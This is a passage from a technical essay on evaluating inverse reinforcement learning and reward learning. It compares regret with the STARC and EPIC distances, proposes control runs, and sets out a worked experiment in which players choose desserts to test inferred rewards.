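Recent work on inverse reinforcement learning comes closer, because it tests rewards in new environments. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) trained a learner on some combinations of a robot's physics and its goal, then tested it on new ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports the worst loss across 1,000 new environments. In one test, a learner that had seen demonstrations in a single environment lost 0.18, while one that chose its environments lost 0.03. A program that copied the demonstrator without inferring a reward lost 0.15, slightly less than the single-environment learner. But both papers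 use expert demonstrators, so neither tests what happens when the planner is unknown.

### Four ways to score a reward function

An experimenter who knows the true reward function can score an inferred one by how well it predicts choices held out of the training data, by the return it leads to in the training environment, by the return it leads to after the environment changes, or by its distance from the true function.

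*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) describes how a wrong reward can go unnoticed. To adapt its example to Mara, suppose she plans perfectly and the canteen also sells a stale bun. The fruit day is worth 2 to her, the cake day 1 and the bun day −3. A learner gets fruit right but swaps the other two, so it values the cake day at −3 and the bun day at 1.

| Score | True reward | Wrong reward |
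|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices predicted | 100% | 100% |
| Value of each day in the old canteen | 2 | 2 |
| Value of each day after the fruit runs out | 1 | −3 |
| Distance from the true reward (0 to 2) | 0 | 1.51 |

Mara always takes fruit, so the wrong reward predicts all her choices. A machine that uses this reward serves her fruit, but when the fruit runs out, it serves her the bun.

The same thing happens in more realistic tasks. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) trained reward models on about 52,000 comparisons of simulated robots, then trained new robots on the learned rewards.

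| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted (%) | Success with learned reward (%) | Success with true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97 | 10 | 83 |
| Feeding a patient | 98 | 60 | 99 |
| Scratching an itch | 93 | 1 | 97 |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training clips showed the spoon approaching from the front, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Each learned reward scored the bad robot higher than a robot trained on the true reward, so poor training of the robots doesn't explain the failures. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low enough expected test error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed test error, some data distributions still allow high regret.

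Return in the training environment can also mislead. Gleave and colleagues tested a method that trains a reward function and a policy together on a maze. The policy scored −5.4, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. But a new policy trained from scratch on the learned reward, in the same maze, scored −27.3. McKinney, Duan and colleagues study this kind of failure in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* and note that many earlier papers didn't check for it. A benchmark should therefore always train or calculate a fresh policy from the learned reward.

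Return after a change is the most direct measure of harm, but it depends on which change is tested. If the canteen ran out of buns instead of fruit, the wrong reward would still get a perfect score. Experimenters should choose a varied set of changes in advance and report the worst result as well as the average.

### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

A distance doesn't require training a policy. It can't simply subtract one set of rewards from the other, because doubling every reward or applying potential shaping changes the numbers but not the best policy. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that ignore such differences. One of them starts by calculating

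c(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s),

where V is the value of a state to someone who acts at random from then on. The result is how much better or worse action a is than a random action, and potential shaping cancels out. Dividing c by its size ‖c‖, the square root of the sum of its squares, removes the effect of scale. The distance between two reward functions is then

d = ‖ c₁/‖c₁‖ − c₂/‖c₂‖ ‖.

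Like the one Skalse and Abate used, this distance depends on how the two reward functions rank policies, but it ranges from 0 (same order) to 2 (opposite orders). Unrelated reward functions are about 1.41 apart.

In Mara's case, a random dessert is worth (2 + 1 − 3)/3 = 0. For fruit, cake and the bun, c is therefore (2, 1, −3) under the true reward and (2, −3, 1) under the wrong one. Both have size √14, and they differ by (0, 4, −4), so d = √32/√14 = 1.51. By this measure, the wrong reward is slightly worse than an unrelated one.

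Skalse and colleagues prove that their distances give an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret. But the distances depend on where actions lead. The earlier rival reward function, under which Mara loves feeling sluggish, is at distance 0 from her true one in the old canteen and at distance 2 in the canteen where cake leaves people alert. Experimenters therefore need to calculate the distance in the new environments too.

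Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC, doesn't depend on where actions lead. It removes shaping by averaging over a chosen set of states and actions, then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). A small EPIC distance limits regret even in new environments. But the limit is at least 16 times the distance times the typical size of the reward added up over time, so a distance of 0.05 guarantees very little.

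EPIC's distances also depend on which transitions are sampled. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true one except near a rarely visited spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. With transitions from random movement, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.069 for a learned reward that worked well, even though a policy trained on Mirage did terribly. When the sample combined random and expert movement, Mirage's distance rose to 0.40. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC also evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those in their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

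In small random environments, the STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. STARC is harder to estimate in continuous tasks. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two reward functions that differed only by shaping, although the true distance was 0. Their estimate for a reward function and its negative was 1.71, although the true distance was 2. Benchmarks should report such reference values because readers can't interpret a learner's distance of 0.9 without them.

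Regret in new environments seems the best main score, since it measures the harm that matters. A distance is a useful second check for errors that the chosen environments miss.

### Controls

A good or bad score doesn't explain itself. Five extra runs would help to find the cause:

- **Reversed signs.** Experimenters reverse the signs of the learner's finished planner and reward function, which leaves its predictions unchanged, then score the result. If the score is as good as the original's, the benchmark can't detect the most harmful kind of error.
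- **True planner.** The learner receives the demonstrators' true planner. If it still does badly, the unknown planner can't be the only problem.
- **Prior only.** The learner answers without seeing any behaviour. If 80 percent of diners are better off with fruit, a learner that always answers "fruit" will be right 80 percent of the time, and a score of 82 percent with the behaviour is unimpressive.
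- **Hidden biases.** Someone else chooses the demonstrators' biases and reveals them only after the method's designers have submitted their final version. The filter that Li and colleagues tested shows how badly a method can do with errors that its designers didn't plan for.
- **Assumption off.** The experimenters remove the assumption that is supposed to rescue the learner and change nothing else, as Shah and colleagues did with the near-optimal start.

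### A worked design

The following design uses real people with assigned rewards. The error rates and the number of matched players are invented, so a pilot study would have to supply real ones.

Players choose desserts in a computer game and earn money for every point. Cake gives 3 points immediately and leads to a sluggish afternoon, while fruit gives 2 points and leads to an alert afternoon, which is worth 0 points. For half of the players, a sluggish afternoon doesn't change the score, so cake is better (3 points against 2). For the others, it subtracts 2 points, so fruit is better (2 points against 1). Each player learns their own rule and passes a quiz on it.

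Each player makes 20 choices at the counter, with two seconds for each and only the desserts' immediate points on screen. Under these conditions, many players who should take fruit will probably take cake. Each player also places five orders a day in advance, with all the points on screen and no time limit.

The experimenters then pair each player for whom cake is best with a player for whom fruit is best but who took cake equally often at the counter. They leave out anyone they can't match. If 400 players yield 120 pairs, the experimenters have two populations of 120 people with the same behaviour at the counter but different assigned rewards.

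The learner is given the immediate points and how often each player took cake at the counter. It has to infer whether a sluggish afternoon is worth 0 or −2 to that player. A machine then uses this inference to choose for the player from a new menu. Pudding gives 1 point and a sluggish afternoon, while water gives 0 points and an alert one. Pudding is therefore worth 1 in total to players who don't mind being sluggish and −1 to the others, who should get water instead. Either mistake loses the player 1 point.

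A learner that sees only the counter choices has an expected score of 120 out of 240, because every player has a twin. A learner that always gives the same answer for the same record will score exactly 120, and one that guesses will score between 105 and 135 about 95 percent of the time. A score of 150 would probably mean the answers had leaked into the data, for example through the order of the files.

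The learner then also receives the advance orders, along with the assumption that people order sensibly in advance. Suppose that players order the right dessert 80 percent of the time. The chance that at least three of a player's five orders are right is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.94,

so a learner that goes by the majority should be right about 226 players. The counter choices can't improve on this, because they are the same in both populations.

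| Run | Expected number right out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Counter choices only | 120 |
| Prior only | 120 |
| Advance orders added, true error rates supplied | 226 |
| Advance orders added, assumption on | 226 at best |
| Advance orders added, assumption off | 120 |
| Best answers with all signs reversed | 14 |
| Hidden group with the screens swapped | 120 |

Without the assumption, the learner treats all 25 choices as equally reliable. If a player took cake at the counter at least 13 times, cake still leads by at least 13 to 12 even if the player ordered fruit in advance five times. The learner will therefore conclude that cake is best for everyone.

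The hidden group is another 120 pairs of players who see all the points at the counter but have to hurry their advance orders. The experimenters match them on those advance orders instead. The assumption is false for this group, so a learner that relies on it should score 120. A learner that still scored well above 120 would have to be using some other assumption.

This version has only one unknown number per player. A larger version should have many unknown rewards and many new menus, so that a learner could get some rewards right and others wrong. The screen also causes the players' short-sightedness, so a good score wouldn't show that the same assumption works for Mara's real lunches.

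### What the results would mean for the theorems

The results could show how much each theorem matters in practice for these players.

| Theorem | Would support its practical importance | Would qualify it | Would leave the question open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No free lunch for an unknown planner | About 120 right with the assumption off, when 226 is possible | Close to 226 right with the assumption on | 120 right from the counter choices alone, which the matching guarantees |
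| Limits of a simplicity prior | A learner with only this prior chooses degenerate pairs | The same learner recovers most players' assigned rewards | Success with simulated players |
| Too few environments | With the true planner, the learner predicts every choice but fails on new menus | One or two extra menus remove the errors | A good score on the old menu |
| Slightly wrong models of the human | A small error in the supplied planner causes high regret on some menus | Regret falls steadily as the planner improves | Results with only the true planner |

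The theorem about Condorcet cycles is not in the table because this design scores each player separately, so there are no majorities to compare.
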